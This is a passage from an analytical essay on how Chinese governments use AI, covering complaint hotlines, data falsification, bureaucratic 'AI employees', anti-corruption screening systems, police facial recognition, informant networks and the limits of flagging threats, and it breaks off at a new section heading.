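A language model could do most of that reading, so AI is more promising for handling complaints than for pollution readings. It could collect every accusation against an official, recognise different descriptions of the same incident, and compare the result with what the prefecture had sent up. The comparison would show if a department had forwarded only 17 of 78 accusations against its own leaders.

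A machine is also better suited to the volume of complaints. Beijing residents contacted the city's 12345 hotline, which takes complaints and requests, 24.195 million times in 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Annual Report' of Beijing's 12345 Citizen Service Hotline Released* (2025). That is about 66,000 contacts a day, far more than a leader's staff could read.

Governments have begun using AI on these hotlines. Liaoning province's hotline added DeepSeek's model to analyse complaints and suggest answers, according to Global Times' *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China* (2025). Guangzhou's hotline also uses DeepSeek. China Services Info's *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* reports the city government's own figures of a 43 percent cut in waiting times and 97 percent accuracy in directing calls.

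But local governments run these hotlines, so the government using the models may be the one people are complaining about. The models could make concealment easier, because a prefecture that once needed staff to find the most dangerous complaints could use a model to find them within minutes and then decide what to do about them. To bypass the prefecture, the centre would need to receive the original calls and messages before local officials could edit or delete them.

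It would also need to look beyond the scores officials report. A People's Daily (2026) article measures a hotline's performance mainly by how many calls get through, how many problems officials resolve and how many callers are satisfied, and describes these measures as a new way for the public to supervise the government. The capital reported resolving 96.7 percent of complaints in 2024 and satisfying 97 percent of the people who made them. These figures may be accurate, but officials evaluated on them would have a motive to press callers for good ratings. A model with access to the recordings could check whether callers sounded as satisfied as the figures suggest.

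An automatic reporting system could not read complaints that nobody had dared to make. Soon Kueh, in *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*, argues that complaining is dangerous mainly when it threatens powerful local officials or the Party's stability. According to reports in 2012, men earned 200 yuan a day for each petitioner they kept from reaching Beijing. The capital's hotline data report for 2025, *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (2026), lists market regulation, housing and traffic among the ten largest categories, but not misconduct by officials. People may take such accusations to other agencies, so this is weak evidence that they are afraid to make them. Still, Eddie Yang's finding that censorship deprives AI of useful data probably applies here too. A system trained mostly on complaints about landlords and noisy roads would learn little about how people accuse a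 county Party secretary.

Payments are harder to hide than opinions, and the central government already had records showing that cities were hiring their monitors. Fisman and colleagues found the suspicious contracts in a finance ministry database. The government also had access to satellite data. An AI system could have compared the contracts with the satellite data every week and listed the cities where a new contract came just before an unexplained drop in pollution. The comparison would not prove collusion, and cities might respond by paying a subsidiary or an intermediary instead. Cowhig (2026) points out in *AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption* that automated auditing also depends on who controls the data and decides what counts as suspicious. In 2024 the government limited public access to the previous three years of records in the database, so outside researchers would now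 find it harder to do this checking for Beijing.

Zhang Xuejun (2026) describes a smaller use of AI, in which a National Bureau of Statistics team in the city of Taizhou checks its labour force survey with two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each month the team receives more than 500 written notes explaining people's answers. The system works out each person's situation from the note, for example that he is recovering from an injury, and checks whether this contradicts the boxes ticked on the form. That should catch careless mistakes, but not an interviewer who invented a person and made the note agree with the form.

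### Learning from tampered data

Whether AI can detect false reports depends heavily on the data it is trained on. Greenstone and colleagues used a neural network to estimate how polluted cities had been before automatic reporting. They trained it on readings from after the switch, so that it learned how PM10 normally relates to satellite measurements and weather, and then applied it to the earlier years. Its estimates were on average 29 percent higher than the levels cities had reported.

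The method works because the researchers could train their model on a period of more reliable data. If cities were already spraying water around the automatic sensors in that period, even the corrected figures would be too low. There may never have been a period of honest reporting to train a model on for most things a leader wants to know, such as whether villagers support a policy or whether a province could cope with a crisis.

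Fisman and colleagues left out a more detailed set of pollution estimates, which combined satellite images with station readings through machine learning, because it was not independent of the stations they were investigating. A leader who used those estimates to check the stations might find reassuring agreement, because the model was trained partly on the readings he wanted to check. An AI system that draws on many sources is a better check on officials only if there are some sources that officials cannot influence.

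Satellite images come closest to meeting that condition, and Chinese authorities are using more of them. In June 2026 China launched a satellite to monitor ancient buildings and archaeological sites. Xinhua's *China uses satellite to beef up cultural heritage protection* (2026) reports that the satellite carries an AI model trained to recognise abnormal construction and can make out details half a metre across. According to Xinhua, older methods, including patrols and local reporting, covered too little ground and produced out-of-date information. Cui's *Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement* (2026) reports that in November an environment ministry official described combining AI, satellites and national data networks to detect water pollution and fraud in vehicle emissions. These are the government's own accounts, so they are better evidence of what it wants to know without asking local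 officials than of how often it succeeds.

Someone still has to act on what satellite images show. Since May 2025, China's top prosecution office has run a platform that gives nearly 400 provincial and prefectural offices access to satellite images of polluted or damaged sites. Xinhua's *China's procuratorates use remote sensing in environmental litigations* (2026) reports that the platform has processed more than 10,000 images. Prosecutors can use them to measure damage and see when it began, without relying on the agency they are investigating. From 2025 to mid-August 2026, prosecutors handled 73,000 public-interest environmental cases, with and without satellite evidence. Of these, 61,000 were administrative cases, which prosecutors bring when a government body has failed to do its job. Winning one usually means obtaining an order for that same body to close the factory or clean the river.

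## What AI does inside the Chinese bureaucracy

Chinese governments also use AI in their own offices. Much of it helps officials with paperwork, and some of it helps discipline inspectors look for corruption.

### Drafting, checking and answering questions

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The plan calls for AI in almost every part of the economy and society, and for AI to play a much larger role in public governance by 2027. Officials should use it to work out what services people need and to process paperwork from start to finish. The plan also calls for AI in bidding for public contracts and in public security. Its provisions on government set no target for cutting staff.

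DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and by early March 72 provincial and city governments had deployed it, according to a Chinese think tank cited in China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (2025). They mostly used it to serve residents and businesses. The city of Guiyang set up a chatbot for questions about the city administration and a system that helps dispatch emergency services. Beijing's city government introduced an "AI civil servant" to advise people registering companies or filling in forms. A shortage of computing power in many parts of the country limited further deployment.

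Futian, a district of Shenzhen, gave AI more of its internal work in February 2025, when it introduced 70 "AI employees". According to China Daily (2025), they handle 240 kinds of task, including document processing, emergency management and attracting investment. They also write first drafts of law-enforcement documents. The district reports that they correct document formatting with more than 95 percent accuracy and have cut review time by 90 percent.

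National rules followed that October. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency, lists 13 uses for large models in government. Some are clerical, such as drafting documents, finding files and sorting incoming calls, but others require judgement, such as predicting market risks, recommending how to handle a law-enforcement case, and assessing whether a policy has worked. However, the models must remain "supportive", and departments must check the models' answers to the public. They can do this through human review, automatic controls or a comparison of several models, so the guidelines do not seem to require a person to read every answer.

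Each AI employee in Futian has a human supervisor who is accountable for all its actions, said Gao Zeng, deputy head of the district's digital services bureau, according to China Daily. Human Resources Online reports that the tools cannot make decisions independently. But the district launched a newer version in March 2026 that runs on the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, and China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) describes it as capable of "autonomous decision-making". This may only mean that it chooses the next step in a task, not that it approves licences. Even so, a supervisor who signs hundreds of AI drafts a week may stop reading them. The software would then in practice be making the decisions, although the supervisor would still be accountable for its mistakes.

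This evidence does not show that any government has cut staff. Futian's figures measure accuracy and time saved, and Gao said the tools would not replace human employees. Longgang, another Shenzhen district, connected DeepSeek to its systems to support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Officials may also spend the time they save on other work. The national guidelines warn against "digital formalism", such as forcing staff to use a system or repeatedly asking them for the same data, which suggests that new technology has sometimes given local officials more to do. So far, the evidence supports the view that AI makes some officials more productive, but it does not show that a Chinese leader needs fewer of them.

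The guidelines could matter more for relations between levels of government. Provinces may run models centrally and supply them to the governments below. Cities must follow their province's requirements, and counties should in principle use a higher government's models instead of building their own. A county would draft documents on a system that its superiors could adjust. The guidelines also require departments to keep logs and audit them regularly. The provinces probably gain more than Xi does, because they would run the platforms. Beijing's main control is the rule that, for common tasks such as answering questions, governments may use only models registered with the internet regulator.

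Private operators gain influence too. The guidelines encourage governments to pay companies to build and run these systems. Futian commissioned a local firm, Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, to develop its AI employees, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen's Futian district launches AI platform to advance government operational efficiency* (2026).

The systems also have limited access to the information a leader would most want. Officials must not enter state secrets, or even confidential work information, into unclassified models. The guidelines allow AI in classified systems, but its use there is supposed to advance "steadily". The models that handle everyday paperwork will therefore probably receive little information about how senior officials view one another or who is lobbying for which post.

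### Zero Trust

Chinese discipline inspectors were using AI to look for corruption long before DeepSeek existed. In a *South China Morning Post* report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off for being too efficient?*, Stephen Chen (2019) described Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had developed with the Party's watchdogs. It could search more than 150 protected central and local databases and map officials' social connections. If an official's savings suddenly rose, or a relative bought a car or bid for a government contract, the system estimated the chance that corruption was involved and alerted the authorities if that estimate passed a set threshold. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had received a road that the government had paid for.

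Inspectors still had to spend many hours labelling suspicious entries to train the system, and they had to check its results because it was poor at explaining how it had reached them. An inspector in Ningxiang, in Hunan province, told Chen that his agency used the results only as a reference and that humans always made the final decision.

Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. That was about 0.6 percent of the roughly 1.4 million people the Party had disciplined over the same period. The system operated in 30 counties and cities that made up about 1 percent of the country's area. The comparison is rough, since these places were poor and remote and may have had fewer officials than average, but the numbers don't clearly support the possibility, raised in Chen's headline, that the system was too efficient for its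 own good.

Its developers had chosen such places to avoid provoking powerful officials. The researchers said some local governments turned it off anyway, including Mayang county, Li county and Huaihua city in Hunan. An inspector in Xiushui county, Jiangxi province, said that no officials wanted to hand over the data, but that they usually did "with a bit of pressure". Others argued that no law or regulation allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. The researchers saw little or no hope of extending the system nationwide.

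It is unclear what happened to Zero Trust after 2019. Its history suggests that a leader who wanted to use such a system to watch local governments would first have to stop them from switching it off.

### Searching subsidies and tenders

Similar methods have since spread much further. In 2021 the rich coastal province of Zhejiang launched a system for monitoring local officials, and in 2022 it expanded the system under the guidance of the CCDI, the Party's discipline commission. According to *用AI查贪官* (马江博说趋势, 2026), a commentary that draws on reports in the CCDI's own media, the system covers 40 policy areas, connects 153 government systems and runs more than 2,900 models. "Model" is a broad term here, since much of the work is comparing records using rules that people have written. Zhejiang's inspectors wrote about 300 such rules based on the methods they had seen in more than 1,000 past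 cases.

One rule helped catch Feng Jiang, who managed state assets in the Zhejiang city of Jiangshan. When the system rechecked old records of a public lighting project, it flagged the winning bidder's score as far above those of the other companies. The tender documents, scores and contract had all appeared to be in order. Inspectors followed up and found that Feng had taken bribes from bidders and, as a middleman, paid off members of bid review committees, according to Reuters' *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* (2026). A court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. A local inspector said there were too many projects for his agency to check them all.

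In early 2026 the national planning agency and seven other bodies issued guidelines for using AI in public bidding, which the AI Plus plan had called for. Under the guidelines, Reuters reports, AI is to flag irregular documents, supervise review committees and provide a "reference" for the authorities that enforce discipline and the law.

Inspectors in Fengjie, a county in Chongqing, built a system of this kind. Chongqing Daily (2024) reports that the county's discipline commission started a platform in 2021 to monitor spending in 392 villages and urban communities, but often could not get the data it needed from other departments. For a new system in 2023, the commission met repeatedly with the departments responsible for welfare, health and farming, and told them not to treat their data as a private plot. It got police data through a city-wide data-sharing programme. The system now covers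 55 kinds of payment from 35 departments.

The commission then turned the official policy documents into 146 conditions for receiving money. For example, a household might be ineligible for the minimum living allowance if it owned a private car. The system checks the lists of recipients against these conditions and flags people who fail them, claim incompatible benefits, or receive unusual amounts or too many payments. One alert led to a village Party secretary who had used his stepmother's name to collect almost 73,000 yuan for clearing a dead villager's house and returning the land to farming. Another revealed that two dead people were still receiving allowances because a village worker had not reported their deaths.

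Lü Jingsheng, who wants a national strategy for using AI against corruption, collected similar examples in an October 2026 article that Cowhig translated. In Yuechi county, Sichuan, a system flagged a nursing home for spending 20 percent more per destitute resident than the county average, and investigators found that the home's deputy director had fabricated care subsidies. In Xuyong, another Sichuan county, a search of nearly ten years of records identified 35 abnormal winning bids and led to formal cases against seven people. The city of Jingmen in Hubei built 43 models that flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries and produced 85 leads.

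Only about 2 percent of the entries in Jingmen became leads. The rest were not necessarily false alarms, because several entries may concern the same person and some may have revealed harmless mistakes. In Zhejiang, the system had issued 198,000 of its most serious alerts by August 2025, and about 30 percent as many leads, 59,000, came from them. The two rates are not really comparable, because the Jingmen figure seems to count every suspicious entry. Lü is also an advocate who chose successful examples, and the local authorities that supply such figures want their systems to look useful. Even if the figures are accurate, a lead is only a reason to investigate, not proof that anyone broke the rules.

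Large language models play a smaller part in this work. In *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (2025), Stefanie Kam of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies describes how the discipline commission in Suihua, a north-eastern city, used DeepSeek in March 2025 to analyse old-age subsidies and found that three dead people were still receiving them. According to Lü, Southeast University has built a language model that can help inspectors at every stage of a case. But in June 2026 the CCDI said it would develop such models "steadily and cautiously". 马江博说趋势 thinks that inspectors mainly use them for guidance and paperwork, and that officials avoid the phrase "AI anti-corruption" because an algorithm cannot legally open a case or punish anyone.

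### Restraining officials from above

The Party presents digital supervision as a restraint on officials' power. The communique of the CCDI's annual meeting in January 2026, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection Agenda for 2026*, called for faster work on a digital discipline system and strict compliance with rules and law in using it. Li Xi, who heads the CCDI, said in his work report to the meeting that digital supervision should follow officials like a shadow as they use their powers through digital systems. Software can also require officials to complete each step of a procedure, which makes it harder to skip an inconvenient one. China Daily's *AI赋能反腐败和国家治理* (2026) similarly argues that AI leaves less room for corruption by reducing what officials can hide, if there are clear rules, public participation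 and accountability.

Fengjie provides some support for this view. Before paying people displaced by reservoirs, the county finance bureau checked its list against the system and removed eight people who were already on the public payroll. The system also identified disabled residents who were not receiving payments they were entitled to, and a follow-up campaign added 449 people to the rolls. Officials now have less freedom to pocket or neglect these payments.

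However, the restraint applies only to power that the leader delegates. Li's report defines upholding the authority of the Party centre, with Xi at its core, as the most fundamental political discipline. If the system worked perfectly, it would make officials follow Xi's rules more closely but would not give them a way to hold him to account.

### Who decides whom to investigate

Whether Xi himself gains much from these tools depends on who runs them. In the cases that inspectors and the media have publicised, a city or county body usually runs them.

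| Place | Who used the system | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Fengjie | County discipline commission | Village officials who stole or mishandled payments |
| Jiangshan | Local discipline inspectors | A manager of state assets who took bribes |
| Jingmen | Inspection office of the city Party committee | 85 leads |
| Nanning | City discipline commission | Executives of a city-owned company who interfered in contracts |
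| Suihua | City discipline commission | Subsidies paid to three dead people |

The low rank of those caught is by itself weak evidence that the tools cover senior officials less. In the first half of 2026 the authorities punished 412,000 people, including 74 at provincial or ministerial level or above, according to Xinhua's *China's anti-graft chief stresses anti-corruption work during local inspection* (2026). That is about one in 5,600, so a few dozen publicised cases would probably include nobody that senior even if the tools covered every official equally.

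The records that inspectors search are more likely to expose low-level officials than senior ones. Ningbo, a city in Zhejiang, monitors home care visits and purchases of school uniforms. Wuhan checks the funds that residents pay into for building repairs. One company with a handful of employees and no construction team had won 116 of these repair projects. Such records can expose a housing official, or a village accountant who claims a dead person's allowance. A provincial Party secretary's corruption is more likely to involve relatives' shareholdings or money held abroad, which a county's subsidy database would not contain.

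Local inspectors also have little reason to search for evidence against their own superiors. When Fengjie built its system, the head of its discipline commission, Huang Wei, also sat on the standing committee that leads the county's Party organisation. His commission wrote the system's rules, and writing a rule that might catch the county Party secretary would have been risky for him. In his report, Li Xi acknowledges that supervision by superiors is remote, by equals soft and by subordinates difficult. To make inspectors less dependent on people they know, the Party has been moving the deputy heads of city and county commissions to other places.

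Some cities have begun to monitor politics as well as money. In August 2026 the CCDI's newspaper described a city system that combines more than 57,000 pieces of data from 27 organisations to assess the "political ecology" of the Party committees under the city's management. The system gives each committee an index, describes its main problems and issues alerts graded by risk. A city's leaders could use the index to decide which subordinates to distrust. They could just as easily use it against an honest subordinate they disliked, because "political ecology" is vague and whoever chooses the indicators has much discretion over what it means. The committees assessed rank below the city leadership, so Beijing would learn little from the system about the city's top leaders.

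Whoever receives the alerts gains power by deciding which to pursue. In Zhejiang, officials confirmed about 145,000 of the 198,000 most serious alerts (73 percent) but passed on only 59,000 leads. Some of this gap may exist because one lead can combine several alerts and many confirmed problems may have required only a refund. Still, a local leader with a file of confirmed but unpunished violations could threaten almost any subordinate with an investigation. This is an inference, as no public evidence shows that anyone in Zhejiang has done so. If such threats became common, AI would make village and county officials easier to replace, but much of the benefit would go to the provincial and city leaders on whom Xi depends.

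Beijing could gain more by connecting the local systems. According to 马江博说趋势, localities share models and rules but have no national platform for handling cases. Li Xi wants the CCDI to integrate its five main digital platforms, including a data centre, and share their resources. He also wants the inspection teams that the Party centre sends to the provinces to make more use of data. Central inspectors with access to the original records could rerun Jingmen's models and ask why the city had ignored a particular entry. Zero Trust's opponents in the counties would also find it much harder to disconnect a system that Beijing ran.

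Central investigators already use data against senior figures. Yang Zekun (2026), in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft*, describes the case of Li Yong, a former general manager of the state oil company CNOOC, who was sentenced in 2025 to 14 years in prison for bribery. Investigators analysed decades of his work records, project documents and business relationships to identify the people he had worked with. More than 83 percent of his illicit gains were abroad, so a search of domestic bank accounts would have missed most of the money. Yang's account does not establish whether data analysis first drew attention to Li or only helped investigators build a case against him once he was a suspect. If they already suspected him, the technology made him easier to convict but did not help select him as a target.

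A national system would strengthen the CCDI first, and would strengthen Xi only to the extent that he could trust the CCDI. The authorities opened cases against 4,119 members of the discipline system's own staff in 2025 and detained 313 of them. In his report, Li Xi calls for strict approval of who may collect and search data, which should make it harder for inspectors to sell information or pursue private feuds. But someone must then approve any search of a powerful official's records, and if the CCDI's leaders hold that authority, they can protect an ally by refusing. Xi could approve sensitive searches himself, but he would then have to know whom to suspect before the system could help him.

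## Whether surveillance reduces the need for police and local staff

Discipline inspectors use AI to monitor officials, and the police use it to monitor the public. There is some evidence that the technology lets police forces hire fewer officers. But city and county governments buy and run much of it, and they still rely on millions of informants and neighbourhood workers for information the cameras don't capture.

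### Fewer recruits after facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied what happened when Chinese police forces bought facial-recognition AI. They matched about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security bodies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. The researchers measured unrest with a database of protests, public demands and threats drawn from news reports.

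When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes the effect of the purchases hard to measure. Prefectures with a lot of police AI also tend to have a history of protest, so a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition caused unrest.

The researchers got around this problem by using the weather, which the police cannot control. When people are already protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest breaks out in a particular prefecture that day. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures and their combinations for the best predictors of local unrest. The researchers then checked whether weather that usually goes with unrest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI.

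A one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's stock of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras halved it. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because people still had to recognise the faces.

The one-quarter reduction applies only to unrest that varies with the weather, not to all protests. The basic estimate is also of borderline statistical significance, though it becomes slightly firmer when the researchers control for population. Prefectures chose how much AI to buy, so those that bought the most may have been better at preventing unrest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues tested several such explanations. AI bought by schools, hospitals and other public bodies made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that technologically advanced governments have fewer protests anyway.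 Controlling for recent police hiring barely changed the result.

The study also has direct evidence that local police hiring was significantly lower a year after a police department bought facial-recognition AI, and that a larger share of recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. This is what one would expect if the software did some of the watching that patrol officers had done, but produced results that someone had to read.

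The staff savings were probably small. The average prefecture in the data hired about 59 police officers a year, or roughly 20,000 across 344 prefectures. China has about 2 million uniformed police, according to China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024). Even if every prefecture had stopped hiring for a year, the force would have been only about 1 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been. But the data may miss many recruits, and the reductions could add up over a decade. The data also predate language models that could read a patrol report, so today's systems might save more desk work than the ones in the study.

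It is also unclear how much this helps Xi. The main analysis covers purchases by prefectures, not by the central or provincial governments. A city police chief who needs fewer patrol officers has more power over his own force, but Beijing still needs him. He can also choose among many suppliers, since 1,095 firms won at least one public-security contract. That gives him some leverage when he awards a contract, but less once his officers rely on a particular firm's system.

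### The people behind the cameras

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that Chinese surveillance depends mainly on labour and organisation. He estimated the system's size from yearbooks that county governments publish, which sometimes inadvertently include sensitive information. He told China Leadership Monitor that between 0.7 and 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, probably serve as general informants, mostly without pay. This rough estimate excludes the more specialised informants whom the police recruit.

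Only about 3 percent of general informants' reports concern political enemies, Pei says in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024). The rest cover what is going on in society, which helps the authorities notice trouble early. A police gazette from Shaanxi province gives a rough breakdown of the police's own informants: about 10 percent infiltrate criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 percent watch places such as railway stations and libraries, and the other half tell their handlers whatever they have been hearing.

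AI could replace some of these people more easily than others. A camera can watch a railway station, and software that reads messages could pick up some of the general talk. But a camera cannot join an underground church, and the church's members may be careful about what they type. People can also defeat much of the technology by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil, but they cannot easily find out which colleague is an informant.

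The authorities also keep lists of people to watch, including repeat petitioners, former soldiers and members of banned religious groups. Pei estimates that two such programmes cover 7.3 to 12.7 million people. Local officials and informants do most of the checking on where these people are. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. At that ratio, the entire uniformed police force could watch 400,000 people if it did nothing else, or at most about one in eighteen of those on the lists.

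Automation could save the most staff here. One officer at a desk can follow many phones, and Pei says the police in Shanghai know a traveller from Beijing has arrived as soon as he turns on his phone. Local authorities could then keep their five-person teams for the few targets who worry them most or who have learned to leave their phones at home.

China's secret police force is fairly small for its population. To match East Germany's ratio of secret police to citizens, China would need about 8.5 million secret police. Pei writes that the "political security protection" units of the Ministry of Public Security and its local branches do most of the domestic political spying, while the Ministry of State Security plays a secondary role. Universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies do much of the remaining work, and Party committees for political and legal affairs coordinate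 them. This probably makes Xi safer, because no single organisation could shut the system down, but it also means he needs many organisations to cooperate.

Many cities now connect this labour to software through grid management, which divides a city into small areas. A typical grid has about 1,000 people, or 300 households. An attendant patrols it and uses a phone app to report problems with safety, traffic, rubbish or social stability. At one attendant per 1,000 people, covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants. Pei thinks the system looks perfect on paper but is harder to run in practice, because attendants need wages and somebody has to make sense of all their reports.

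A language model could help with the reports. Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, already automates part of the next step. 董 (2025) describes a busy shopping district there in which a "digital hub" detects problems as they appear on a command-centre screen and assigns them to the responsible department. The district has also merged police beats with its grids and organised households into groups of ten to keep watch together. Its managers report that they have dealt with 15,000 everyday matters and cut complaints about obstructive street stalls by 90 percent. They reduced the complaints by marking out 97 trading spots and guiding vendors to them. Staff still had to deal with the vendors, though the hub may have replaced a dispatcher.

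### Who pays for surveillance

Official spending on internal security doubled from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022, though one might expect it to fall if technology were making control much cheaper. The government's total spending also doubled between 2013 and 2024, according to ChinaPower's *Making Sense of China’s Government Budget*, so security spending grew roughly in line with the rest of the budget. For 2025 the authorities planned to spend 1.545 trillion yuan on public security (朱 2025, *China Youth Daily*), about 5 percent of planned spending in the general budget. These totals do not separate wages from equipment, so some cameras may have replaced people.

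The budget figures are more useful for working out which level of government pays. The central government spent 243.8 billion yuan on public security in 2025, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Report on the Execution of the Central and Local Budgets for 2025* (2026). Local governments must therefore account for about 84 percent of the planned total, close to Pei's estimate of 85 percent. Much of the central government's share goes to the paramilitary People's Armed Police, whose central budget was 178.8 billion yuan that year, according to ChinaPower's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*.

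Beijing has some control over this local spending, because its transfers paid for about 42 percent of what local governments spent from their general budgets in 2025. But it cannot easily make a city maintain its cameras when the city is short of money. Local governments' revenue from their separate funds, which rely heavily on land sales, fell by 8.2 percent that year. Pei told Cheung that people wrongly imagine high technology saves money. Facial-recognition cameras stop working when they are dirty, China is dusty, and the data networks need regular repairs and upgrades. He expects a weak economy to hurt the technology before it hurts the human network. But a city with less money could instead buy software and hire fewer people, particularly as AI gets cheaper, so a budget shortage could either increase or reduce staffing.

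Surveillance can also create more police work by revealing more people to arrest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu argues that a ruler who cannot tell which citizens oppose him has to keep most of them reasonably content, partly through public services that benefit supporters and opponents alike. Surveillance lets him identify his most determined opponents and repress them individually, so he can spend less on everyone else. Xu compared changes in Chinese counties as they acquired digital surveillance systems and found that surveillance increased public-security spending and arrests of political activists but reduced the provision of public goods.

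These findings are compatible with the drop in police hiring, because a county can recruit fewer officers and spend the money on equipment. But Xu's evidence suggests that local governments saved money on public services, not on security. A leader who relied on this approach would depend less on the public's goodwill and more on the people who make arrests.

### How many innocent people a system flags

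So far, AI has shown the most promise in following people the police already suspect. Finding unknown opponents in the general population is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that even much better AI could not solve this problem, because real threats are so rare.

In a city of one million people with 100 real threats, a system that classifies both threats and innocent people correctly 99 percent of the time would flag 99 of the threats. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 999,900 people, or 9,999 innocents, so only about one in a hundred of the people it flagged would be a threat. Across the whole country, the same error rate would produce about 14 million false alarms, which is more than the number of people Pei estimates are on the two watchlists now. He thinks the system could collapse under the strain if unrest spread to another 1 percent of the population.

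But Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they conclude that no amount of computing power can change this. Their result depends on how often the system flags innocent people, and a better system would flag fewer of them.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Threats flagged | Innocents flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
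| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

If the system correctly cleared 99.99 percent of innocent people, as in the third row, the police would have about 200 people to investigate instead of 10,000. Threats may be rarer than assumed here, and one example in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* has only ten in a million people. The system would then flag about ten innocent people for every real threat, but the police would have only 110 people to investigate, which a city of a million could manage.

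A single test would not have to be this accurate if a second test checked the people it flagged. Suppose the second test was also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Of the 10,098 people flagged by the first test, it would still flag about 98 threats and 100 innocent people. At present, the second test is often a home visit by an officer. An AI system could take over some of these checks if it used different evidence from the first system, such as bank records instead of messages. If both systems learned from the same police files, they would probably make many of the same mistakes.

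### What would limit the accuracy

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but cause the system to miss more real threats, and the authorities might not know how many. To find out, they would need a reliable list of people who had been threats. Police files are a poor substitute because they leave out everyone who avoided suspicion and include people the police wrongly suspected. A system could match those files almost perfectly just by learning whom the police tend to suspect.

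Repression makes the data worse, as Eddie Yang found with censorship models. Twitter posts made up for some of that loss, but the police have no equivalent source for someone who keeps his plans off his phone and tells only two friends. People also keep adapting after the police start using a system, by inventing new slang, changing platforms or meeting in person. More computing power would help the police retrain their models faster but would not recover unrecorded conversations.

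Some future protesters also have no plans to protest when the system examines them. A man who has never criticised the government may join a demonstration next month because his bank has stopped letting him withdraw his savings. Nothing in his past would single him out. A system that noticed the trouble at the bank might still predict that some of its customers would protest. Predicting that a town will soon have a protest is easier than predicting who will take part, and it may be enough to let a government send police in advance, though the government would still need those police.

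These problems matter less when the authorities already know whom they are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is good at confirming a suspect's identity in a controlled setting and at sorting leads for people to review. Pei thinks the present system's biggest limitation is that it cannot foresee unknown threats. Better AI could reduce that limitation, but for now AI saves more labour in following known people than in finding new ones.

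AI might also save labour by frightening people. If citizens believe that a system sees everything, they may censor themselves even where nobody is watching, leaving the police with less to do. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking at them. But when people pretend to be loyal, the ruler finds it harder to learn how unpopular he is, and they may stop being afraid once they see the system fail.

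### Local officials with a switch

The red health codes that reportedly kept Henan's bank depositors at home reduced the need for police without making local officials more obedient to Beijing. Officials would once have needed police at stations and on the roads to stop the depositors. With the codes, a few people with access to the system could block the depositors' travel, and the people checking codes at stations and building entrances would unknowingly enforce that decision.

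Beijing had good reason to want to hear from those depositors. It could have made it harder for Henan's officials to misuse the health codes by requiring medical evidence for each change of colour and checking the records for suspicious patterns, such as a group of red codes among customers of the same few banks. AI would be well suited to that check, but it would work only if Beijing received records that Henan's officials could not alter and someone there was willing to act on what it found.

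The incident also showed the public that officials could change a code for political reasons. Other people had received red codes without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* treats grievances like these as one cause of the protests of November 2022, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper. Anger about the codes is hard to separate from anger about the lockdowns. Surveillance did not prevent the protests, and on 7 December Beijing announced its broadest relaxation of the pandemic rules. The authorities also detained or pressured some participants, and a system that can identify known faces is much more useful for that than for preventing protests.

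The protests caught Beijing by surprise partly because they happened on a Saturday. Many officials were off duty, Pei told Cheung, and those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from Beijing, where the Politburo did not meet that day. He thinks that if a government fails to act within the first 24 hours, many others will copy the protesters. Software could have reported the crowds within minutes, but the delay came from officials who would not act without orders. Xi could give them more freedom to decide, which would make him more dependent on their judgement. Or he could authorise an AI system to issue orders in his absence, but then he would have to trust the system and whoever ran it.

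In either case, the leader would still depend on the police to obey. Iran's rulers installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but many women continued to defy it, and the cameras did not stop millions from joining protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived because armed men were willing to fire on the crowds.

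## Whether AI protects the leader from generals and Party rivals

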